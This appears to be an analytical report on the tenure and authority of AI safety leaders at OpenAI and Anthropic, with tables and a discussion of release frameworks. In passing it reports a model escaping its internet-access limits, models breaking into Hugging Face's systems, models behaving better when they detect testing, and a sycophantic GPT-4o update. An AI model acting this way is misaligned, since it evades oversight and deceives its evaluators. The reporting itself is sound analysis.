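Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, six months before OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team. It moved most of the staff to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Candela, who had run responsible AI work there when the company was still called Facebook, had left before the break-up. By early 2026 Summer Yue was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta created in mid-2025, so she had held that post for well under a year.

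These dates show that at least one large AI company dissolved a safety team and spread its staff among product groups before OpenAI did. Each date marks only the start or the end of a term, so the dates don't show whether the three companies keep safety heads longer than OpenAI does.

### Founder status, experience and press coverage

Eleven safety heads at OpenAI and Anthropic have finished terms whose approximate length is known. The table gives Sutskever's formal term and counts Candela's and Weng's from the day they jointly took over preparedness.

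| Person | Company | Co-founder | Time at the company before the post | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidecke | OpenAI | no | about 3 years | 20 months |
| Achiam | OpenAI | no | about 7 years | 16 months |
| McCandlish | Anthropic | yes | about 2.5 years | up to 13 months |
| Sharma | Anthropic | no | about 1 year | 12 months |
| Leike | OpenAI | no | about 2.5 years | 10 months |
| Sutskever | OpenAI | yes | about 7.5 years | 10 months |
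| Madry | OpenAI | no | about 6 months | 9 months |
| Candela | OpenAI | no | about 4 months | 8 months |
| Scandinaro | OpenAI | no | none | 6 months |
| Weng | OpenAI | no | about 6 years | 4 months |
| Schulman | OpenAI | yes | about 8 years | 3 months |

Founders and non-founders stayed about equally long, with a median term of 10 months for the three founders and 9.5 months for the other eight. With so few people, one more departure could change either figure noticeably. The table also leaves out terms that may still be running, including some of the longest. Among these are Kaplan's, which would tend to raise the founders' median, and Leike's at Anthropic, which would tend to raise the non-founders'.

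Relations among the founders probably matter more than founder status. Sutskever lost his influence at OpenAI after he tried to remove Altman, and Schulman left to join a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together because they disagreed with it about safety, and they have stayed together since. When McCandlish gave up the officer's post, a colleague of equal standing took it the same day. OpenAI has sometimes had to hire from outside or leave a post empty.

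Experience inside the company is a more promising explanation. Madry, Candela and Scandinaro had all been at OpenAI for six months or less when they took charge of preparedness, and none of them lasted longer than nine months. A newcomer doesn't yet know which colleagues will help and has few favours to call in. Heidecke and Achiam had been there for years and lasted much longer. But Weng and Schulman were also veterans, and they had the two shortest terms in the table. The three newcomers also held the same post, so the difficulty of that job may explain their short terms. We can't separate the two explanations until someone with long service at OpenAI leads preparedness alone.

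Thin press coverage makes terms look longer than they are. Reporters noticed within weeks when Candela and Scandinaro gave up the preparedness post. Hubinger's rise to lead alignment science became widely known only because he answered a colleague's resignation on X and news reports about his answer mentioned his title. If he had said nothing, an outsider would probably still have listed Leike as the only head and counted Leike's term as unbroken. A change in who runs responsible scaling or the Frontier Red Team could easily go unnoticed in the same way, since few newspapers would report it.

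But coverage can't explain the whole difference. Anthropic's workforce more than doubled within months in 2025, to about 2,300 people, according to Observer. Growth that fast usually splits posts and brings in new managers above the old ones. Leike led alignment research before the expansion and still did in November 2025, whereas leadership of OpenAI's alignment work had passed from Leike to Schulman and then to someone else within a single summer.

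## What departing safety leaders said about their authority

Some departing safety leaders have said why they left, four of them at some length: Jan Leike in May 2024, Miles Brundage in October 2024, Mrinank Sharma in February 2026 and David Robinson in October 2026.

Departing safety leaders seldom complained that someone had overruled them, refused them resources or left them out of decisions. Of the about 17 separate claims in their statements, two plainly concern authority, both made by Leike, and two more are borderline. The remaining 13 concern the company's culture, the pace of work, the state of the field or the person's own plans.

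| Person and what they led | Authority | Borderline | Culture, pace or the state of the field | Personal plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, co-lead of superalignment at OpenAI | Disagreed with the leadership over priorities; struggled to get compute | none | Safety came second to products; too little preparation for the next models | none |
| Brundage, AGI readiness at OpenAI | none | Limits on what he could publish | No lab is ready for AGI | Time for other research; independence; job largely done |
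| Sharma, safeguards research at Anthropic | none | none | Pressure to set values aside; a world in peril | Poetry and "courageous speech" |
| Robinson, safety transparency at OpenAI | none | Could hardly change the company from inside at its pace | Fixing problems only after they appear; launches too fast; missing expertise; alignment science lagging behind | none |

Another reader might divide the statements differently, but none of the four claimed that a company had released a particular model against their advice.

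### Overruled or refused resources

Leike explained his resignation on X on 17 May 2024. He said he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) over the company's core priorities, and that the dispute had reached a breaking point. He also said his team had sometimes struggled for compute, which made its research increasingly hard. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the posts the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

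Leike's claim about compute is the best-supported claim about authority in the four statements, because half a dozen people told Kahn the same thing. His account of the disagreement over priorities is vaguer. Every executive loses some arguments of that kind, and Leike didn't describe a decision he thought should have been his to make.

OpenAI hardly contested either point. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer reply, Altman and Brockman defended the company's approach to testing but did not address the compute shortage.

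Safety leaders aren't the only people who lose arguments over compute at OpenAI. Jerry Tworek, who led the company's work on reasoning, one of its most successful lines of research, left in January 2026 after seven years, saying he wanted to do research that was hard to do there. According to Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, people close to him said the leadership had rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, which ended in a standoff with Pachocki, the chief scientist. Tworek's case makes Leike's complaint weaker evidence of a problem specific to safety posts, although OpenAI had publicly promised Leike's team compute and doesn't appear to have promised Tworek any.

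Brundage objected to the limits on what he could publish at OpenAI. He had access to the company's leadership through what he called his "dream job", advising its executives and board. But OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's policy, but that "for me the constraints have become too much".

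Fortune compared this with Altman's anger at Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, over an AI safety paper she had co-written that implicitly criticised the company. Control over publications is different from control over models, but it matters to an adviser because his advice is harder to ignore if he can also argue for it in public.

Brundage also wrote that he had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps in OpenAI's preparations. The essay gives little support to a reader on X who concluded that they must not have been listening, since he would always have had more to say. It calls recent additions to the board a step in the right direction, and in his farewell message Brundage told colleagues that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. OpenAI offered his next organisation funding, free use of its models and early access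 to new ones, without asking to review what he published, but he had not decided whether to accept.

### Culture and pace

Robinson made the most detailed complaint about culture. He led the writing of the 12 safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, and he helped draft the Preparedness Framework. He ranked below the head of safety systems, and Reuters described him only as a safety employee. But he stayed three and a half years, so he probably saw more launches from the inside than any head of preparedness did.

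His essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as saying that the problem lay deeper than "specific rules or new laws". He mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as models become more capable.

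Much of his evidence came from failures that OpenAI had disclosed itself, including the attack on Hugging Face. In another, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access after the company had tightened its controls. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) explains that the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as its designers had intended.

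Robinson wanted labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that in his time at OpenAI he never met a colleague who had worked on safety in aviation or nuclear power or on risk control in finance. OpenAI did not address this point in the replies quoted in the press. He also wanted a new science of alignment before anyone built much more capable systems, partly because models may now detect when researchers are testing them and behave better as a result.

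Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that OpenAI responded by citing tighter security in its research and testing systems, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring. The company had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week after the model failed its safety tests, which supports its claim that it holds models back when necessary.

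Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, wrote that they "try to make good choices", and did not blame a particular manager. If he is right, giving one safety executive more power would not be enough, because that person would share the company's habits. But authority and culture are hard to separate here, since a safety head who could stop a training run until someone had tested the automatic shutdown might have found the fault in time.

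Leike's remark about shiny products was a complaint about OpenAI's culture, and such complaints were not new. In Fortune (2024), Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group, traced the company's troubles in May 2024 to a culture that had grown out of "super-hyper-growth".

Sharma's resignation letter is much less specific. His team at Anthropic studied misuse, the tendency of models to flatter users, and how relying on a chatbot could leave people less able to run their own lives. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". He mentioned "pressures to set aside what matters most", but said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society as well as in the company.

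Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. The pressures could have included a manager overruling him, or they could have been only the ordinary strain of working at a fast-moving company. He warned that the world was in peril from several crises, not only AI. According to Tech Brew (2026), he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry.

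Ethan Perez, who also leads safety work at Anthropic, said Sharma's research had been "critical" to raising the level of safety at Anthropic and other labs, according to Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry*. This praise did not address Sharma's remark about pressures. It is also unclear how much authority Sharma had, since he led a research team, though the headline calls him a safety chief.

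### Leaders who left quietly or with praise

When John Schulman left OpenAI in August 2024, he wrote that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI". He said the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it and that he wanted to return to hands-on technical work. TechYes reported that Altman thanked him and credited him with much of OpenAI's early strategy.

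Schulman and Leike may both have been telling the truth. OpenAI had just had an embarrassing public row over compute and may have treated Schulman, Leike's successor, better. Schulman had also taken no part in the attempt to fire Altman.

Lilian Weng wrote in November 2024 that she was ready for a reset after almost seven years and was extremely confident the safety systems team would continue to do well. Johannes Heidecke, who took over that team, made no known complaint when he left in 2026. Neither appears to have publicly discussed how much authority the head of safety systems had.

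On 14 May 2024, Sutskever wrote in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and his colleagues. The message probably did not give his full opinion, since he had voted to fire Altman six months earlier and soon afterward founded a rival company devoted to safe superintelligence.

People who leave quietly may also speak up later. Joshua Achiam did not complain publicly when OpenAI closed his mission alignment team or when he left in July 2026. That October, after OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, he wrote that the company had disclosed too little. He wanted to know what kind of information the three had mishandled, since he thought only that could justify such a drastic step.

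Complaints about a leader's authority sometimes come from other people. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how OpenAI's models should behave, joined Anthropic in early 2026. Briefly reported that, according to two people familiar with her exit, OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not comment, and "impossible" may have described the problem rather than the support she received. It would be a clear case of weak authority if she lacked the means to carry out the task.

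### What distorts the testimony

From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which often made up most of their pay.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune, brought the clause to public attention. He refused to sign the exit papers and told Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, about the terms. Her article appeared on the same day as Leike's posts. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week, the company removed the clause from its exit papers and released former employees from it, except where it bound both sides.

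Silence or praise from anyone who left OpenAI before it dropped its non-disparagement clause is weak evidence that they were satisfied. Sutskever wrote his farewell three days before news of the clause broke, though it is unclear whether he ever signed it. Schulman, Weng and Heidecke all left after OpenAI dropped the clause, so it can't explain why they did not criticise the company.

Ordinary confidentiality probably distorts the record more now. A former safety head can describe a careless culture without revealing secrets, but to show that Altman overruled her on a launch, she would have to disclose what she recommended, what the tests found and what he decided. Complaints about authority are therefore probably rarer in public than in private, and the two clear claims out of 17 may understate how often safety heads lose such disputes.

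Many Hacker News readers of Robinson's essay were also suspicious of people who raise moral objections only once they have their shares, 爱范儿 reported. One reader elsewhere proposed that anyone who resigns from an AI company for moral reasons should disclose how much stock they held and how much they had sold. Others replied that only people with savings can afford to speak, and that this doesn't make what they say false. The replies are more convincing. A former employee who still owns shares loses money if criticism lowers their value, so the criticism is, if anything, a little more credible. The disclosure would still be useful, because someone who has sold everything risks much less.

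A new job at a rival gives a departing leader a reason to make the old employer look bad. Leike soon moved to Anthropic, which benefits when customers think OpenAI is careless. Schulman also joined Anthropic, to work with Leike, but he praised OpenAI's support for alignment. Ties to the old employer can make a statement less critical. Brundage, who was considering OpenAI's offer of support, thanked Altman for comments on a draft of his essay.

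Press coverage favours critical exits. Entrepreneur presented Sharma's departure as part of a wave of people raising alarms, although he had given no specific reason for leaving. Tech Brew paired his story with that of Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who had resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. Several reports of Robinson's essay, including those in The Indian Express and NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit*, drew on the same Reuters story, so they add little evidence beyond it. In a passage quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, Robinson himself called his resignation "something of a cliché" and said he was joining "a parade of former colleagues".

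### Robinson's choice and the case for staying

According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed at OpenAI to fight for a fundamental change in its thinking, but the company was moving so fast that this was next to impossible. "Next to impossible" is the site's paraphrase, and he may have put it less strongly.

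This is the closest Robinson came to complaining about his authority. Someone who spends every month preparing the safety report for the next launch has little time to argue that the company should plan launches differently, and if he never makes the case, nobody has to overrule him. His experience doesn't show that a head of safety systems would have had the same difficulty, because a more senior person with a larger staff might have found the time.

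Two years earlier, Brundage had made the case for staying at AI labs in the essay explaining his own departure. He argued that regulation settles few of the important decisions there, so the outcome depends on the people who work at the labs and the culture they create. He thought some policy research was better done outside the companies, but that this was less often true of safety and security work. By that reasoning, Robinson should have stayed. Brundage thanked a David Robinson for commenting on a draft. This was probably the same man, in which case he knew the argument long before he decided to leave.

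A public resignation puts pressure on the company, but it may also discourage other careful people from working there. Their absence matters mainly if the leaders can be persuaded, since they are the people most likely to persuade them. Whether to resign publicly therefore depends on whether the leaders will listen, which outsiders find very hard to judge. In an online discussion of such departures, one former OpenAI employee wrote that distrust of the leadership had been a significant reason for leaving and that bad safety policies had not. Winning an argument over a policy would do little to reassure someone in that position.

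Leike's case is some evidence that leaving can get results. His team's requests for compute failed while he was at OpenAI. Less than three months after he complained in public, Altman renewed the promise of 20 per cent of compute, although in a form that was easier to keep. Leike's posts, Kahn's reporting and the senators' letter probably all contributed.

Safety leaders can also stay and criticise the company openly if their employer tolerates it, as Evan Hubinger has done at Anthropic while helping to lead its alignment research. Anyone at OpenAI considering this in October 2026 would have had to think about the three dismissed safety staff, whose departure The Wall Street Journal reported the day before Robinson's essay appeared.

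## Who can hold back a model, on paper and in practice

The companies' rules for turning a test result into a release decision, and the models that OpenAI held back in 2026, are better evidence of what a safety head can stop than departing safety leaders' statements, which don't settle the question.

### OpenAI's rules in 2023

The first version of OpenAI's rules, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dates from December 2023. Under these rules, the Preparedness team tested models for dangerous capabilities and kept a scorecard that rated each kind of risk low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its ratings with safeguards were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if those ratings were high or lower.

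The team was to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. A head of preparedness who thought Altman was ignoring a danger could therefore show the directors the evidence without asking him. This was probably the strongest written power the post ever had, though the leadership could make the reports less frequent. The team could also ask the advisory group for an urgent review if a severe risk was developing quickly.

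The Safety Advisory Group assessed the team's case, and its chair sent the case to the leadership with proposed next steps. The chief executive or his delegate made the decision, which the board could reverse.

OpenAI illustrated the process with an invented case. The Preparedness team finds a better way of prompting a model and predicts that the company's cyber risk will become "critical" within six months, when a new model finishes training. The team asks for an urgent review, and the Safety Advisory Group accepts its evidence. OpenAI stops developing the new model only after the chief executive agrees, and the pause lasts until safeguards can keep the risk at "high" or below.

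Press coverage focused more on the board's role, as in KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the board's power to overrule because it gave directors an alternative to firing the chief executive, which they had tried a month earlier. He also asked how OpenAI would keep the directors fully informed and make sure they felt able to use the power.

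### The 2025 revision

OpenAI kept the last steps of this process almost unchanged when it revised the framework in April 2025. The earlier steps changed more.

| Step | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Preparedness team | No team named |
| Who receives the results | Safety Advisory Group, leadership and board, every month | Safety Advisory Group, before a release |
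| Who can ask for an urgent review | Preparedness team | Nobody named |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Who can overrule | Board | Board |
| Who appoints the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |

The second version mentions neither the Preparedness team nor its head. The closest role is an unnamed "safety organization leader", who oversees the framework with the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI published this version a few weeks after Candela gave up the preparedness post, so it may just describe the company as it was then. But the change also let OpenAI leave the post empty for the rest of the year without breaking its own rules.

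OpenAI also dropped the monthly report to the board. In 2023 it promised to send directors the relevant documents without their having to ask. In 2025 it promised the board's safety committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports. Directors can still get the same information, but they may need to know what to ask for.

The Safety Advisory Group gained some small powers to decide matters itself. It approves OpenAI's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm and decides whether the framework applies to a model when that is unclear. The second power could matter a good deal for models such as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not treat as a frontier model.

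OpenAI also loosened its limits on release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. This comparison slightly overstates the change, because the old limit applied to a model's risk with safeguards in place. Before such a release, OpenAI would also have to admit publicly that it was loosening its limits, find that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

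Still, a fixed limit is useful to an adviser. In 2023 Madry could have pointed to a "high" rating and told Altman that the company's own rules forbade the release. His successors would have had to argue about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a judgement on which the chief executive has the final say.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that he was "overall happy" to see the update. But he objected that OpenAI had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained to be better at dangerous tasks, according to Obsolete. Without such tests, safety staff have less evidence for their recommendations.

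The heads of Preparedness and Safety Systems reappear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, but only among those who may propose changes to it. OpenAI's legal department determines which changes are needed. The section on responsibility for managing risk lists two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish, and no individual executive. For release decisions, the framework refers readers back to the April 2025 process.

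OpenAI announced another rewrite of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. It listed no new version on its safety news page between early October and early November, so the 2025 process probably still applied in late 2026.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has had more formal power than any head of preparedness at OpenAI. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer together decided whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards were good enough. The officer's duties included approving training and release decisions, so on paper the officer could refuse to approve one.

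Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, kept the officer's position but dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. An officer who wants a pause will now find it harder to cite a rule that requires one, and depends more on persuading the chief executive.

In August 2026, after OpenAI had slowed work on its next model, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public. The episode shows that a lab whose safety executives only advise can slow down before a lab whose officer shares in the decision. It isn't evidence that Anthropic's officer was weak, because the officer may well have agreed that the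 safeguards were enough.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company draws up a response plan when tests suggest that a model is close to a dangerous level of capability. Corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council then review and approve the plan. This gives them more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations about releases. But the framework doesn't give any named safety executive a veto, so Anca Dragan's authority would depend on her place in those bodies and on how they vote.

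### The Safety Advisory Group after Agarwal

A committee could make safety work less dependent on any one executive. OpenAI seems to have had this in mind in 2025, when it put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group instead of naming a new head of preparedness.

In practice, much of the group's power belongs to its chair, who makes final decisions when needed. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, chair since about February, handled "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards were necessary. Her role was part of how OpenAI had reduced its dependence on a head of preparedness.

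Agarwal left the company in July 2026, and it is unclear whether she still chaired the group then. Her one-year term should have ended around February unless the leadership reappointed her, and Axios described her only as someone who had previously led safety teams. OpenAI does not appear to have named her successor or published a list of the group's members. If the chair changed between February and August, the public would not know who was responsible for the group's recommendations in August.

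One advantage of the arrangement is that the group existed under Madry, Candela and Scandinaro and throughout the vacancy, so there was always somewhere to send a test result. Another is that OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so a new chair can read why her predecessor asked for a particular safeguard. When a head of preparedness leaves, by contrast, his successor may lose access to much of what he knew.

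However, the leadership appoints the members and can decline to reappoint them after a year. A chief executive who is tired of a cautious member can let her term run out without firing her or explaining why. Fixed terms usually protect independence when they are long and somebody else makes the appointment, but one-year terms granted by the person who receives the advice probably weaken it.

By early August 2026, Agarwal, Heidecke and apparently Scandinaro had given up their safety posts. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had critical cyber capabilities. The process could therefore still produce a very unwelcome finding within weeks of losing three of the people who knew it best. But the evidence in this case was strong, and a written rule set out what should follow. Losing an experienced chair would matter more in a borderline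 case, where the leadership could reasonably decide either way.

### The board's committee

The Safety and Security Committee is better protected from the chief executive because its members are directors, whom he cannot reassign. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent board committee with the authority to delay launches, according to Peters of The Verge. The committee had recommended the change after a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Its members were Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Altman had belonged to the original committee but was no longer a member, and OpenAI declined to tell Obsolete why.

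The committee has also had steadier leadership than the teams it oversees. Kolter still chaired it during the Musk trial in 2026, and by then he had served longer than any head of preparedness.

The committee's weakness is that it depends on others for information. Kolter is also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the company's leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests for major releases. If the cyber specialists thought a model was dangerous and Altman thought they were exaggerating, the directors would have received the Preparedness team's own report under the 2023 rules. Under the 2025 rules, they might hear about the disagreement only from Altman, unless they asked for the documents or an employee used the company's procedure for raising concerns.

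No public report appears to describe a launch that the committee delayed. In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever stopped one, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may have used its power in private, the leadership may have avoided proposing anything the committee would reject, or the committee may never have seriously challenged a release.

### Short tests and rejected advice

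There are few documented cases of OpenAI releasing a model after someone responsible for checking it had objected. The clearest, which did not involve a preparedness test, came in April 2025, when some of the company's expert testers reported that an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, seemed slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial had liked it. The update flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days and later admitted that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

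The testers were right, but they had only an impression to set against the numbers cited by those who favoured the release. A safety executive with more authority might have made the same mistake. The episode is better evidence that OpenAI underweighted some kinds of warning than that its safety heads were powerless.

Lack of time is a more common complaint. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week before its launch that May, when Madry was still head of preparedness. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for staff. The Financial Times report of April 2025, which OpenAI disputed, included a similar complaint about later models.

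A short test can weaken a safety head's authority without anyone overruling her. If the results arrive on Friday for a Monday launch, recommending a delay would upset several departments' plans, and she may not have had time to confirm a worrying result. The 2025 framework sets no minimum time for testing. OpenAI planned to rely more on automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, and to add slower expert investigations when the Safety Advisory Group asked for them. Automation may well make short tests more reliable, but it doesn't give people more time to debate the results.

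### The Astra slowdown

OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra on 7 August 2026, the morning after reaching it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the conclusion to several days of internal tests and to expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards.

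This closely resembled the hypothetical case from 2023, except that the warning came from a finished round of tests rather than a forecast six months ahead. OpenAI also no longer seemed to have a head of preparedness to request an urgent review.

Someone at OpenAI must have decided that a partial pause was enough, but the company's written rules were stricter. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards for that level. It had also expected to update the framework before any model got that far. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had described treating a model as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, which weakens any defence that it had not yet confirmed Astra was at the Critical level.

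OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced further measures on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff carried out smaller ones to check the models' behaviour. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety.

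Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new monitoring system would check every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processed. The system was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed, and OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Two years earlier, managers had routinely refused the superalignment team's requests for compute. OpenAI was evidently willing to devote compute to safety work once its senior executives considered it urgent.

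Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. It isn't publicly known whether any safety staff had asked for monitoring beforehand. If they had, this would be the most serious known case of OpenAI rejecting their advice. Otherwise, they had made the same mistake, and more authority would not have helped them prevent it.

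Altman also defended the slowdown, writing on X that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities were outpacing safety work, Axios reported. In their explanations, neither man said who proposed the pause or whether anyone opposed it. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to Altman or someone he had chosen, so he must at least have accepted the slowdown, but he could have done so on the advice of Jain, Glaese, Pachocki or the Safety Advisory Group.

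Under OpenAI's old structure, the decision about a critical model always belonged to the chief executive. The Preparedness team was in charge of the measurements, and outsiders could hold it responsible for those. The Next Web's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) gives the team too much credit when it argues that a named team "owned that call" and that the decision has now moved to unnamed senior staff in the teams that build the products.

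The slowdown is also weak evidence of any individual's influence because OpenAI had other reasons to act. It had publicly committed to stopping work on such a model, and it had just disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI told Fortune that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made the work more urgent. A chief executive with little interest in his safety staff's advice might also have slowed down under those conditions.

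OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity, and it at first limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers. The safety staff may have got everything they asked for in those weeks, or wanted much longer. OpenAI does not appear to have published the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so outsiders can't compare it with the decision.

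### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Around the end of September, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety tests. This is stronger evidence of caution than the August slowdown. OpenAI had still released the earlier Astra model, with extra safeguards, but it gave up the planned launch of the successor while it was preparing to sell shares and had good reason to show investors a new product.

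Jain, by then OpenAI's head of safety, gave the reasons for the decision. In August the company had left most of the explaining to Altman and Pachocki. Her role this time may be a sign that she had more influence by the autumn, though companies often ask the person who knows a subject best to explain someone else's decision. Jain could have recommended shelving the model and persuaded Altman, or Glaese and Chen could have decided that it needed more research before it was worth releasing.

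The framework allows the chief executive to name somebody else to make the decision, so Altman could have delegated it to Jain. That would have given a safety executive at OpenAI real decision-making power for the first time, though only over one model. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such delegation, and it is more likely that Altman approved a recommendation.

OpenAI held back two models within about three months of merging safety with research and losing several of its safety leaders. This is some evidence that people could still get a warning through to the top after those departures. It doesn't show that the remaining safety heads had much authority, because it isn't publicly known who first argued for either delay or whether Altman needed persuading. Employees may be able to find out, since the 2025 framework lets them request a summary of a model's test results and of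 the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on its level of capability, though OpenAI may withhold the most sensitive details.

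## How long safety heads stay, compared with other executives

Outsiders can work out roughly how long each safety head stayed, though they can't tell who persuaded OpenAI to hold back Astra and its successor. The table covers the terms at OpenAI and Anthropic whose length is known at least approximately, counted to the end of November 2026.

| Post | Holder | Start | End | Months | How it ended | Certainty of the dates |
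|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, preparedness | Madry | Oct 2023 | July 2024 | 9 | Reassignment | Good |
| OpenAI, preparedness | Candela | July 2024 | March 2025 | 8 | Reassignment | Good to within weeks |
| OpenAI, preparedness | Nobody | March 2025 | Feb 2026 | 10 | Scandinaro hired | Good to within weeks |
| OpenAI, preparedness | Scandinaro | Feb 2026 | July 2026 | 6 | Reassignment | End rests on one newspaper report |
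| OpenAI, superalignment | Leike | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 | Resignation with a public complaint | Exact |
| OpenAI, superalignment | Sutskever | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 | Resignation | Exact, but inactive after Nov 2023 |
| OpenAI, alignment | Schulman | May 2024 | Aug 2024 | 3 | Resignation | Good |
| OpenAI, mission alignment | Achiam | Sept 2024 | early 2026 | 16 | Team dissolved | End approximate |
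| OpenAI, safety systems | Weng | by July 2024 | Nov 2024 | at least 4 | Resignation | Start unknown |
| OpenAI, safety systems | Heidecke | late 2024 | July 2026 | 20 | Resignation | Start approximate |
| OpenAI, safety systems | Jain | July 2026 | none known | 5 so far | Unfinished | Good, but began as interim head |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | McCandlish | autumn 2023 | Oct 2024 | up to 13 | Handover to Kaplan | Start approximate |
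| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Kaplan | Oct 2024 | none known | 25 so far | Unfinished | Indirect evidence that he is still in post |
| Anthropic, alignment science | Leike | mid-2024 | Nov 2025 or later | at least 17 | Unclear | End unknown |
| Anthropic, stress-testing | Hubinger | early 2024 | July 2025 or later | at least 18 | Probably promotion | End unknown |
| Anthropic, safeguards research | Sharma | early 2025 | Feb 2026 | 12 | Resignation | Start approximate |

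Miles Brundage, Mia Glaese and Sandhini Agarwal are left out because their start dates are unclear. Chloé Bakalar is left out because her ethics job may not count as heading a safety function. Weng also co-led preparedness with Candela, but she is listed only under safety systems to avoid counting the same months twice.

### Averaging terms that have not ended

An average of completed terms usually understates how long executives stay, because those who stay longest are the most likely to still be in their jobs on the day of the count.

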